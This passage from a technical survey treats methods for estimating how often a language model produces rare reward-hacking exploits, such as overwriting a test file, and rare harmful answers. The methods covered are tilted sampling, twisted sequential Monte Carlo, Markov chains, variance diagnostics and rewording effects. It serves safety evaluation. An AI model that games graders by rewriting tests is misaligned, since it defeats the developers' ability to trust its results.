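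RARETRAP needs only 200 calls, its headline figure, when at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts produce the behaviour, because it then reports the plain count. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. In four tests, Eshra and colleagues compared five splitting runs with plain sampling, and the average estimate fell within the plain count's 95% interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover.

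RARETRAP's probability also differs from p because it is an average over artificial prompts. Changing the surrogate model shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat the results as a way to compare models, not as rates to expect in ordinary use.

They also warn that tied scores can bias the estimate. A pass-or-fail reward is the extreme case. Almost every answer to the running example's problem scores zero, so no threshold can separate the best tenth. Counting the tests passed would break some ties, but it would also favour progress towards an honest solution. A more promising score is the average log-probability of starting a command that opens the test file for writing, which is the surrogate suggested for Iterative Unalignment.

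## Sampling from the reward-tilted distribution

The maximum of the KL-regularized objective is β ln Z, where Z is the base model's average of exp(r/β). This follows from J(π) = β[ln Z − KL(π‖π\*)], because the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π is the reward-tilted distribution π\*. An estimate of Z therefore shows the highest objective value training could reach at a given β, and samples from π\* show how much of that value would come from exploits.

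### Z in the running example

If the base model never solves the problem honestly, an answer earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Then

$$Z = 1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}, \qquad q^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{Z},$$

where q\* is the share of exploits in the tilted distribution. For p = 10^-6:

| β | Z | Best objective value, β ln Z | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00015 | 0.00003 | 0.015% |
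| 0.1 | 1.022 | 0.002 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | 2.1 | 0.05 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 486 | 0.31 | 99.8% |
| 0.04 | 72,000 | 0.45 | more than 99.9% |

Above β = 0.072, the best value is close to zero, so there is almost nothing to gain from training. Below 0.072, it is close to 1 − β ln(1/p), which is the full reward minus the KL penalty for the 13.8 nats needed to exploit every time. A plot of β ln Z against β therefore bends at about the β below which exploits make up most samples.

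Z doesn't show which outputs earn the reward, so a developer has to look at samples from the tilted distribution to find out. Suppose the grader also gives 0.5 to a correct but slow program, which the base model writes in 1% of answers. As β falls, slow programs first replace failures and make up 59% of the tilted distribution at β = 0.1, when exploits make up 0.9%. Exploits overtake slow programs at β = 0.054 and make up 69% at β = 0.05. Yet β ln Z at β = 0.05 is 0.33, close to the 0.31 in the table.

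With a pass-or-fail grader, Z depends only on β and the total probability of passing, so an estimate of that probability gives Z at every β. Sampling from the tilted distribution is more useful when rewards have more than two levels, because the outputs that contribute most to Z can then change with β. In either case, sampling from the base model estimates Z poorly because it usually misses rare exploits.

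### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo builds many answers at once and copies the promising ones along the way. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues combine it with *twist functions*, which predict the future reward of a partial answer. If $h_t$ is the twist after t tokens and g is the proposal that supplies the next token, the algorithm repeats three steps:

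1. Extend each of the K partial answers by one token drawn from g.
2. Give each answer the weight $\frac{\pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{g(y_t \mid y_{<t})} \cdot \frac{h_t}{h_{t-1}}$. At the last token, use the true exp(r/β) in place of $h_t$.
3. Draw K answers from the current set with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and continue from those.

Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an estimate of Z. The estimate is unbiased for any positive twists because each twist appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, and so cancels. Bad twists only increase the variance. Weighted ensemble sampling also copies partial answers, but it assigns copies by bin instead of by predicted reward.

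The optimal twist is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible continuations:

$$h_t^* = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid y_1, \dots, y_t\right]$$

Before the first token, h\* equals Z. At later tokens, β ln h\* is the best objective value still achievable from that point, which reinforcement learning researchers call the soft value.

In the earlier example of 1,000 partial answers, only the ten that name the test file can end in an exploit, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. At β = 0.05, the optimal twist is about 48,500 for each of the ten and 1 for the rest. The average twist across all 1,000 is 486, which is the value of Z in the table. After resampling, about 998 of the 1,000 partial answers are copies of the ten. At β = 0.2, the optimal twist for the ten is only 1.015, so resampling changes almost nothing.

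Even after a perfect resampling step at β = 0.05, only about one run in ten contains an exploit if the base model writes the rest of each answer without further resampling. Zhao and colleagues therefore also use the twists to choose tokens. Their *twist-induced proposal* multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next token by the twist after adding that token, then normalizes. With optimal twists, this proposal samples exactly from π\*.

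### Learning the twists

Computing the optimal twists exactly is infeasible, so Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to approximate them. At each token position, they minimize the KL divergence from the true distribution of partial answers under π\* to the distribution that the current twists imply. The gradient is a difference between two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\nabla \ln h_t\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\left[\nabla \ln h_t\right],$$

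where $\pi_t$ is the base model's distribution over partial answers multiplied by the current twist and normalized. Training raises the twist on beginnings of answers from the target and lowers it on beginnings that the current twists already favour, which is why they call the method contrastive. They chose the same direction of the divergence as the cross-entropy method, so that the twists don't undervalue beginnings that are common under π\* and cause resampling to discard them early.

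The first average needs samples from π\*. When these are too rare to collect, the researchers sample complete answers using the current twists and weight them by their true reward. This works if some answers receive a higher reward than others. If all are ordinary failures, as they usually would be in the running example, the weighted samples contain no information about exploits.

### Upper and lower bounds on ln Z

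The logarithm of an unbiased estimate of Z underestimates ln Z on average, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. To get an upper bound as well, Zhao and colleagues include one exact sample from π\* among the K answers and keep it through every resampling step. The average of the resulting logarithms is then at least ln Z.

The running example shows why both bounds are useful. Suppose a researcher draws batches of 1,000 answers from the base model at β = 0.05 and doesn't resample. Nearly every batch contains no exploit and gives an estimate of 0 for ln Z, so the lower bound is about 0.013. When each batch includes one exact sample from the target, and that sample is almost always an exploit, the upper bound is about 13.1. The true value is 6.19. Repeated estimates of zero might look reliable on their own, but the gap of 13 nats between the bounds shows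 that 1,000 answers are far too few.

Drawing the exact sample takes the most compute. Rejection sampling can do it by keeping each base-model answer with probability exp((r − 1)/β), but in this example it keeps only about one answer in a million. An exploit from an already trained model can't replace the exact sample, because that model may produce the various forms of the exploit in different proportions.

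The main test of the bounds targeted TinyStories-33M stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Obtaining exact samples could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Importance sampling with the base model as the proposal generally found no such stories. Adding resampling with learned twists eventually made the two bounds converge, and using the twist-induced proposal did so with orders of magnitude fewer samples. With that proposal, resampling made no noticeable difference.

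The bounds can also measure how far a trained policy is from the optimum. In a second toxicity test, the reward was the logarithm of the classifier's toxicity probability, and β was 1. A policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, ended with a KL divergence of 0.98 nats from π\*, so its objective value was 0.98 below the best possible. The twist-induced proposal was slightly further away, at 1.11 nats. When the divergence was measured in the opposite direction, which penalizes neglected outputs more, the twist-induced proposal was closer, at 1.07 nats against 1.32 for PPO. This suggests that PPO covered the toxic stories less evenly, which would make it a worse proposal for estimating probabilities.

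### Later work on twists

*Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) changed the base model to make the twists easier to learn. In its tests with the same story model and reward, rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of stories at β = 1 and 0.06% at β = 0.1. Because exp(r/β) never exceeds 1 for this reward, the acceptance rate is an estimate of Z, and the best objective values are about −4.6 at β = 1 and −0.74 at β = 0.1. The average toxicity of the accepted stories was 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.91 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the base model.

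At β = 0.1, twist training works poorly because the base model seldom writes text that the target weights heavily. Kim and colleagues therefore alternate between fine-tuning the model on stories from the twisted sampler and training new twists for the fine-tuned model. The new weights include the ratio between the original and fine-tuned models' probabilities, which keeps the target fixed at the original model's tilted distribution instead of tilting it further each round.

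The samples came closer to the target over the rounds and combined toxicity and diversity better than models fine-tuned with GRPO. But the KL divergence from the target to the twist-induced proposal fell only from 7.97 to 7.03 nats in the first round, and to 7.02 in the second. At 7 nats, a typical target story is still about 1,100 times less likely under the proposal than under the target. The proposal may be good enough for generating toxic stories, but it is a weak basis for estimating Z. An acceptance rate of 0.06% is also about 600 times the exploit probability in the running example.

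A twist can predict reward well across prompts and still be useless for resampling. In a test with a reward for repetition, *LatticeSMC* (2026) trained a twist that explained 90% of the variation in future reward across prompts. Among partial outputs for the same prompt, its correlation with future reward was −0.04. Resampling compares only outputs for the same prompt, so differences between prompts cancel. Averaging several such twists or weakening them didn't help, because they contained no useful information for ranking outputs within a prompt. For exploits, a twist of this kind might learn that hard problems lead to more exploits without learning which partial answers will lead to one.

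Other changes aim to reduce computation. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that earlier twist designs either had limited capacity or needed two passes through a network for every token. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends twists to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes. Earlier methods for these models usually estimated the twist by repeated sampling during generation, whereas this paper trains it in advance.

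Some tasks don't need a learned twist because a program can check the constraint as the model generates text. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) found that applying such checks at each step was about ten times more efficient than methods that don't. A program can easily recognize a command that overwrites the test file, but only after the model has taken the improbable step of writing it.

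### Cutting an answer and regenerating the rest

Dorman and colleagues sample from the tilted distribution by repeatedly revising one complete answer. Their method, transition path sampling, comes from the simulation of molecules. Each step of the chain works as follows:

1. Cut the current answer at a random position.
2. Let the base model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new answer with probability min{1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β)}, and otherwise keep the old one.

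This rule holds when the old and new answers have the same length. If their lengths differ, the exponential is also multiplied by the old length divided by the new one. The base model's probabilities cancel because it also writes the new ending, so the method works with any model that can continue a given text, even if its token probabilities are hidden. After enough steps, the chain produces answers with the probabilities given by π\*.

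A single chain doesn't reveal Z, so the researchers run chains at several tilts and combine them. Let $\alpha_k$ be the share of all samples that came from penalty $\beta_k$. Each sample in the pool gets the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{r(y)/\beta_k} / Z(\beta_k)}.$$

The average of w exp(r/β_j) over the pool must equal Z(β_j). This gives one equation for each penalty, and solving them together gives all the Zs. Chemists call this method the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, or MBAR. The pool also includes ordinary base-model samples, for which Z is 1. The estimate of p is then the average over the whole pool, counting each exploit as w and every other sample as zero. The method works only if neighbouring tilts produce overlapping sets of answers.

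The same weights work when the chains use a score other than the reward. This matters for a pass-or-fail grader, whose reward can't guide the chain towards an exploit. In the running example, every failed answer earns zero, so the chain accepts every revision and keeps moving among ordinary answers unless it happens to find an exploit. If it reaches one at β = 0.05, it accepts a given non-exploit with probability e^-20, or about two in a billion, and is effectively stuck. Dorman and colleagues state that tilting by a yes-or-no property is ineffective, and suggest a smoother score that correlates with it, such as the number of suspicious words.

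### Results on TinyStories

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a smaller version of the story model. They measured how often its 100-token continuations of a story about a rhinoceros were hard to read, and how often the continuations were unusually likely or unlikely. For each score, they ran chains in both directions at ten gradually increasing strengths of tilt and generated about 400 million tokens. They compared the results with 4.2 million ordinary samples, which contained about as many tokens.

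The combined chains gave estimates for scores that never appeared in the ordinary samples, at probability densities several orders of magnitude lower than those samples reached. Their confidence intervals in the tails were also much narrower relative to the estimates. On four other prompts, the chains reached further into the tails in all but one case, but there is no independent reference for those tails. When the researchers doubled the chains' length, some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size, so they consider those estimates reliable only to about the right order of magnitude.

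Chains with a strong tilt towards hard-to-read text often got stuck in repetition. One story had a character named "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" for most of the remaining text. The model gave such text a high probability, even though nothing like it occurs in normal stories. Any revision that broke the pattern would have made the score less extreme, so the chain rarely accepted one.

Early tokens are also hard to change. A revision affects the tenth token of 300 only if the cut falls before it, which happens about 3% of the time, and then the base model has to regenerate almost the whole answer. If the first few lines of an answer set up an exploit, a chain may sample many endings to that plan and never reach a different one. Dorman and colleagues suggest swapping current answers between chains at different tilts, or using models that can rewrite the middle of a text.

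### Two tests on events with known probabilities

Yang and colleagues ran their own version of the Markov chain method on five of their single-token events, using GPT-2 Small and ten-token outputs. The score was the target's average log-probability, which gave the chains a graded signal. A full estimate used 128,000 outputs. By their accounting, it took 1.38 times as much compute as one estimate with Iterative Unalignment, including the compute to train the latter.

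| Target token | Reference probability | Markov chain estimate | Share of chain outputs with the token | Iterative Unalignment estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 × 10^-4 | 6.0 × 10^-4 | 0.10% | 6.2 × 10^-4 |
| "atten" | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 7.4 × 10^-6 | 0.007% | 7.5 × 10^-6 |
| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10^-6 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10^-6 |
| "sembly" | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 0 | 0 | 9.4 × 10^-8 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10^-8 |

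The Markov chain method roughly matched the reference down to probabilities of about 10^-5 and found nothing below that. The match for "atten" is based on only about eight outputs, some of which may repeat the same text. The tilt made "mere" less than twice as common as in the base model, and "atten" about six times as common. "iminary" would have had about a 20% chance of appearing at least once in the same number of samples from the base model.

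The chains nevertheless passed the Gelman–Rubin convergence check, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. If every chain samples ordinary text and none reaches the event, the chains are similar to one another and they pass the check.

The developers of a competing method ran this test, using one schedule of tilts for all events and no tuning. Their strongest tilt multiplied an output's weight by only 2.7 for each additional nat of score, which may be too little to reach the rarest tokens. A stronger tilt might have found more of them, but it might also have trapped the chains. For scores in the tens, Dorman and colleagues' own rule of thumb would have given an even weaker tilt, although they advise experimenting for each problem.

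Yang and colleagues also tested a particle method based on twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Instead of using a learned twist, it sampled 20 two-token continuations of each partial answer and used the target's average log-probability along them to decide which partial answers to copy. Over ten token events with probabilities between 10^-6 and 10^-9, its efficiency averaged 0.87 times that of plain sampling. Repeated resampling left copies of only a few high-scoring beginnings, so the final outputs resembled one another. Two tokens may also be too few to show which beginnings lead to the event. Zhao and colleagues' trained twists might do better, but Yang and colleagues didn't test them because training them requires examples of the event.

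## Why variance is hard to control in text, and how to check an estimate

A sample can contain many exploits and still give an estimate that is wrong by orders of magnitude. This happens when most of the exploit probability p lies in outputs that the sampler rarely or never produces. Several features of text make it likely that a sample will miss these outputs, and a sample that misses them often looks more consistent than one that includes them.

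### Weights multiply over tokens

An output's importance weight is a product of one factor per token, so small differences between the proposal and the base model compound. Suppose the proposal typically shifts the probability of each drawn token by about 10%, which adds about 0.01 to the variance of the log-weight. If the log-weights are roughly normal with total variance s², the effective sample size is this share of the actual one:

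$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-s^2}$$

| Tokens | Variance of the log-weight | Effective share of samples | Draws worth one equally weighted draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% | 1.6 |
| 300 | 3 | 5% | 20 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 |

At 1,000 tokens, half of the expected total weight comes from about one in 1,300 draws. About two-thirds of 500-draw runs contain none of these draws, and those runs usually give estimates that are too low.

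Estimates of p become noisy when the weights vary among the exploits. This can happen when a steered model also writes the ordinary code differently. Switching back to the base model partway, as Angell and colleagues do, limits this variation. A long prompt adds no factors to the weight, as Yang and colleagues point out, but reasoning tokens do.

Yang and colleagues suggest that penalizing divergence at every token may explain why their method kept working as outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens. But 50 tokens is an easy test, because a variance of 0.01 per token would reduce the effective sample size by only 40% at that length.

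### Scattered exploits and discrete tokens

Exploits are more scattered than failures in many engineering problems, where a small change to one failure produces another and a search can spread outwards from the first one it finds. A program that rewrites a test file shares few tokens with one that exits before the tests run, and a program halfway between the two usually gets no reward. A method that makes small changes to a known exploit can therefore find its variants but will rarely find a different kind.

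Training a proposal can widen the gaps in its coverage. Each update favours the forms of the exploit that the proposal already produces and can make the others less likely, so later batches are even less likely to contain them.

Gradients also cannot be used directly to find an exploit. A small change to the model's weights changes the token probabilities slightly, but the sampled token either stays the same or switches to another, so a yes-or-no test on the sampled text has no ordinary derivative. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by multiplying the gradient of each output's log-probability by that output's reward, but if no output in a batch earns a reward, the resulting gradient estimate is zero.

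Yang and colleagues instead hold the drawn tokens fixed and differentiate a surrogate score. Their profanity classifier, for example, scores a text by adding up one number per token. The surrogate replaces each number with its average over the model's next-token probabilities, which have a gradient. But the model computes those probabilities only for the beginnings it has sampled, so the gradient contains no direct information about beginnings it hasn't sampled.

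The same difficulty affects penalties meant to keep the weights even. When Yang and colleagues measured the divergence on base-model outputs, the penalty failed to control the exploit weights because those outputs almost never contained the exploit. Penalizing only outputs that contained the exploit did not restrain early training. A chi-squared penalty at each token produced weights that spanned many more orders of magnitude than those under the KL penalty.

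Splitting and sequential Monte Carlo copy promising beginnings, which reduces the variety of early text. Suppose an algorithm starts with 1,000 equally weighted partial answers and each round draws 1,000 from the current set with replacement. About 370 disappear in the first round. After ten rounds, about 160 of the original beginnings survive. After 300 rounds, one for each token of a 300-token answer, only about seven remain, and unequal weights would leave fewer. Resampling less often slows the loss, and so does resampling separately within bins, as in weighted ensemble sampling.

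### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples needed is roughly

$$n \approx \exp\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid E)\,\|\,g\big)\big],$$

where g is the proposal and π₀(·|E) is the base model conditioned on the exploit event. For plain sampling, g is the base model itself, so the divergence is ln(1/p) and n is about 1/p. If a proposal exploits half the time with the right mix of exploits, the divergence is only ln 2.

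The formula gives the approximate number of samples at which estimates start to become accurate, not the number needed for a 10% error. It is also less precise when the log-ratio of the two distributions varies more between exploits. If the log-ratio varies by several nats, the required number of samples can exceed the formula's value by a factor of roughly e raised to that number of nats.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found that the relative error vanishes if and only if the ratio π₀(y|E)/g(y), divided by n, tends to zero in probability, where y is an exploit drawn from the base model.

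In the two-route example, route A accounts for 90% of p. The difference matters when the proposal takes that route in only 0.05% of answers. Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula gives about 720 samples, but a run of 720 has only a 30% chance of including a route A answer. The ratio for a route A exploit is 1,800, so Beh and colleagues' condition requires n to be well above 1,800.

Variance can overstate how many sampled exploits an estimate needs. With the log-normal weights above, the divergence is s²/2, or 5 nats at 1,000 tokens, and the log-weight has a standard deviation of 3.2. Several thousand exploits would usually give a reasonable estimate, even though 22,000 are equivalent to only one equally weighted draw in terms of variance. But at 10,000 tokens, the formula gives about 5 × 10^21 exploits.

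A developer cannot calculate the divergence in advance because it depends on the unknown exploits. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that this limits their theory's practical use for deciding when to stop sampling.

### Why a bad estimate can look healthy

An exploit that never appears in the sample adds nothing to the measured variance, which is why the effective sample size was perfect in the two-route example when the sample missed route A.

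*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) shows that a sampler can have a high effective sample size while missing most of its target. On a target with eight separate clusters, a sampler that reproduced one cluster exactly had an effective sample size of 98% to nearly 100% of the actual sample size but missed 87% of the target. Neural samplers that had learned two of the clusters had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% and missed 78% to 87% of the target. These targets were continuous distributions, but the same argument applies to text because weights computed on one part of a distribution contain no information about the size of the rest.

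*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the derivation of the usual formula for effective sample size relies on so many assumptions and approximations that it is hard to consider the formula even a reasonable approximation.

Other diagnostics can also fail when the sample misses important outcomes. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that stopping when the estimated variance falls below a fixed tolerance is unsound, because the rule will probably trigger by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, not on how hard the problem is. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, but also give an example where this check fails. Suppose one of N outcomes has half the target's probability, the others share the rest equally, and the proposal samples all N equally often. Until that one outcome appears, the weights are all equal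 and the largest share is tiny, but the estimated total is only about half the true value.

The Pareto-k diagnostic measures how heavy the tail of the largest weights is. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) gives the example of a target with two separate peaks that hold 80% and 20% of the probability. An approximation that matches either peak alone gets the best possible score. To look for missed peaks, the paper recommends fitting the approximation several times from widely spread starting points.

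Estimating the divergence from the sample doesn't solve the problem. In a toy example, Yang and colleagues used a proposal that concentrated on one side of the event region. Most batches missed the other side, so they gave estimates of the chi-squared divergence far below the true value. In the original two-route example, where 5% of answers use route A, any batch that misses route A gives an estimate of zero, while the true value is about 8.

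The KL divergence from the proposal to the target was much easier to estimate in the toy example, but it does little to reveal a gap. Among exploits, it is 2.29 nats when route A makes up 0.05% of the proposal's answers and 2.30 nats when the proposal never takes route A.

One check that takes little compute is whether the weights of all draws, including ordinary answers, average about 1. Xu shows that if the proposal never produces some of the target's outputs, the average falls below 1 by exactly the target probability of those outputs. This can reveal that a proposal misses much of the base model's ordinary behaviour. But if p is 10^-6, missing every exploit lowers the average only from 1 to 0.999999.

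A low effective sample size is still a useful warning. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* used logged games from one trained policy to estimate the scores of others. The model had 0.5 billion parameters and played Wordle with 156 possible words. As a fraction of the samples, the effective sample size was 0.00 for every reward-hacking policy tested. For a policy that had drifted only slightly, the estimated score was 0.397, close to the 0.385 to 0.401 measured in actual play.

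The policy that had genuinely improved the most also had an effective share of only 0.03, so the collapse was not specific to hacking. The study is weak evidence about exploits that emerge in training. It used a single seed, and its hacking policies imitated a scripted player because seven attempts to produce hacking by reinforcement learning had failed.

### Measuring an estimator's error

Yang and colleagues argue against using relative mean squared error to measure the accuracy of rare-event estimates, though it is the obvious choice when p is known. It is the average of (p̂/p − 1)² over repeated estimates p̂. An underestimate adds at most 1 to the sum, even if p̂ is zero, while an estimate ten times too high adds 81 and one a hundred times too high adds 9,801. The measure can therefore depend on overestimates so rare that a few hundred repetitions don't include one.

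Measuring improvement over plain sampling can also make a bad method look good. With 128 samples and p = 5 × 10^-9, plain sampling has a relative mean squared error of about 1.6 million, while a method that always returns zero has an error of 1 and so looks more than a million times better. Yang and colleagues saw this in practice when the token event with their worst estimates, which were widely scattered and mostly too low, showed the largest improvement over plain sampling.

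They prefer the 95th percentile of the absolute log error, |log₁₀(p̂/p)|. A value of 1 means 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low, and an estimate of zero has infinite error. With 128 samples per estimate, Iterative Unalignment averaged 1.17, or a factor of about 15, over 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7. This measure doesn't show how large the errors are in the worst 5% of runs, so a developer who can run an estimate only once should also look at those errors.

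Parulekar and Liu want a measure that stays finite at zero and can penalize underestimates more heavily. Earlier work on the same task avoided infinite losses by first adjusting the estimates with a curve fitted to known probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's loss for a single estimate is

$$\int_{p}^{\hat p} (t - p)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt,$$

where the small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. Apart from the effect of ε, over- and underestimates by the same factor cost the same at α = 1.5. At α = 2, an estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4.

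### Repeated runs and second proposals

These measures need the true p, which is unknown for the exploit of interest. A developer can start by repeating the estimate with new random seeds, retraining the proposal each time because fresh draws from the same proposal have the same gaps. Large differences between runs show that the estimate is unstable.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because they can all miss the same form of the exploit. If each training run has a 10% chance of finding a particular form, five runs all miss it 59% of the time and 30 runs all miss it 4% of the time. Xu observed a similar failure in a search for a target's eight peaks. The search found four peaks with 8 restarts and the same four with 32, so the results looked settled, but the estimate of the missing share was off by 0.29.

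Comparing two proposals is more informative if they come from different methods, such as a steering vector and a surrogate. A large disagreement between their estimates is mainly a reason to doubt the lower one, because gaps in a proposal's coverage usually lower its estimate. However, a single output with a huge weight can also inflate the higher one.

A developer can also use exploits sampled from one proposal to check another, because any text's probability can be computed under both. In the original two-route example, suppose a second proposal favours route A. Weighted under the first proposal, its exploits would have 90 times the weight of the first proposal's usual exploits, which would reveal the neglected route. Two proposals trained on the same examples or surrogate may miss the same exploits, and this check would not reveal them. Weighted ensemble sampling provides a more independent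 comparison because, as Liu and colleagues stress, it draws every token from the base model, but it may give an estimate of zero for very rare exploits.

An exploit that the base model produced without any steering is especially useful for checking an estimate. By Beh and colleagues' condition, the exploit's weight divided by p should be far below the number of samples. In the version of the example where route A appears in 0.05% of answers, a route A exploit has a weight of 0.0018. If a run of 1,000 answers missed that route and estimated p at 10^-7, the ratio is 18,000, far above the number of samples, so the estimate cannot be trusted. A single exploit from the base model would have a 90% chance of revealing the error. Finding one takes about 1/p outputs on average, but earlier samples from the same model may already contain one.

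### Events with known probabilities

Testing the method on an event whose probability is known can reveal coding errors, such as weights computed at the wrong temperature, as well as failures of the method itself. Yang and colleagues' token events serve this purpose, because adding up a token's probability at each step until it first appears gives p on average. To prove this, note that a token v can make its first appearance at only one of an output's n positions, so the test for whether it appears is

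$$\Phi(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{y_t = v\}\,\mathbf{1}\{v \text{ is not among } y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\}.$$

Given the tokens before position t, the probability that the next token is v is π₀(v | y₁, …, y_{t−1}), which the model computes anyway. Replacing the first indicator with this probability leaves the average unchanged:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \pi_0(v \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\,\mathbf{1}\{v \text{ is not among } y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\}\right]$$

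For example, suppose v has probability 0.1 at the first of two positions and 0.2 at the second if it hasn't appeared yet. The true probability that v appears is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The 10% of outputs that start with v contribute 0.1 each, and the other 90% contribute 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 each, so the average is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.28.

One set of outputs is enough to estimate the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but the method works less well when an event needs several tokens. For three tokens in a fixed order, the estimator can add up the probability of the last token only after the first two have appeared. The relative standard error for the rarest such event was 7%, compared with about 1% for single tokens that were hundreds of times rarer. A rewritten test file needs many tokens in sequence, so this method cannot provide a reference for it. Success on token events also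 does not show that a surrogate covers every way of rewriting the tests.

Testing the method on a planted exploit comes closer to the real task. A developer could fine-tune a copy of the model until about one in 1,000 of its answers contains an exploit, measure the rate over 100,000 answers, and have someone who hasn't seen the exploit estimate that rate. This tests whether the method can find an exploit that its user didn't design it for. But fine-tuning may leave an unusually clear trace in the model's activations or produce mostly one form of the exploit, and either would make a planted exploit easier to find than a natural one.

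The developer can also compare the method with plain sampling on natural exploits that are common enough to count, for instance on another prompt or at a higher temperature. At p = 10^-4, a million outputs contain about 100 exploits, which is enough to estimate p to within about 10%. Agreement on these exploits doesn't guarantee accuracy on rarer ones, as the Markov chain method showed when it failed on the rarest token events.

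### Reporting zeros

Estimates of zero belong in the results. If a proposal produces the exploit in 1% of its outputs, 37% of 100-sample runs will contain no exploits. Discarding those runs and averaging the rest would overstate p by 58%. Reporting only a typical run could hide how often the method fails.

If 10,000 outputs sampled from a proposal contain no exploits, the 95% upper limit of 3 × 10^-4 applies only to the proposal's exploit rate, not to the base model's rate p, which could be larger. If a tenth of the outputs come from the base model, the weights are at most 10, so the 95% upper limit on p is 3 × 10^-3. Without a cap on the weights, finding no exploits gives no useful limit on p.

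Xu proves that no method that examines a target at finitely many chosen points can rule out having missed a large region. Random sampling from the base model avoids this problem because it draws from every region in proportion to its probability. A developer who needs a guarantee should therefore report the upper limit from plain sampling alongside the importance-sampling estimate, even when the limit is thousands of times higher.

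## From one prompt to many

A training run uses thousands of prompts, and the exploit probability p can differ enormously between them. Suppose a run covers 10,000 coding problems and samples eight answers to each. On 9,999 of the problems p is 10^-6, and on the last one it is 0.1. In its first pass, the run has a 57% chance of producing an exploit on that last problem and an 8% chance of producing one on any of the other 9,999. Reinforcing the exploit on that problem may then make it more likely on the others.

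A developer who tested 100 of the 10,000 problems, chosen at random, would miss the risky one 99% of the time. They would then estimate the average p at about 10^-6, however precisely they measured p on each problem, while the true average is 1.1 × 10^-5.

### Averaging over prompts

Let p(x) be the exploit probability on prompt x. For a training run, both the individual values and their mean across prompts matter. The mean determines how many exploits to expect before training has changed the model.

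If a developer draws prompts at random and samples k answers to each, for N answers in total, the variance of the estimated mean is

$$\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p) + (k-1)\,V}{N},$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean of p(x) and V is its variance across prompts. For a fixed N, one answer to each of many prompts therefore gives the most accurate mean. In the example, taking 100 answers per problem makes the variance about ten times as large.

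Sampling one answer per prompt doesn't show which prompts are risky. Developers usually know their training prompts in advance, so they could estimate p(x) for each one. But Iterative Unalignment needs 38,400 training outputs per event, or 384 million for 10,000 prompts. A proposal that works across prompts, like the steered models of Angell and colleagues, is more practical.

Importance sampling also works on the prompts. Suppose the developer suspects 100 of the 10,000 problems, perhaps because the model never solves them honestly, and takes half of all draws from them. Each draw from the suspected problems gets an extra weight of 0.02 and every other draw gets 1.98, which keeps the estimate of the mean unbiased. If the risky problem is among those 100, it comes up 50 times as often as before.

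### The effect of rewording

Small changes in wording can change p(x) substantially. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3 to reword each harmful request in their benchmark in 25 ways, without trying to get around the model's safety training. Grok-3 refused four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309. Importance-sampling estimates showed that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

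For two of the models, the riskiest rewording of "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" was "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" The rewording raised the estimated probability from 9.3 × 10^-7 to 0.19 for Phi-4 and from 2.0 × 10^-4 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen figures are more trustworthy, because Phi-4's first estimate is so low that a gap in the proposal's coverage could explain it.

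These pairs show the worst of 25 rewordings, and choosing the highest of many noisy estimates favours overestimates. But a check with 100 ordinary samples per request, on a subset of 100 requests, confirmed that the selected rewordings were much riskier:

| Model | Harmful answer in 100 samples, original wording | Same, riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% of requests | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
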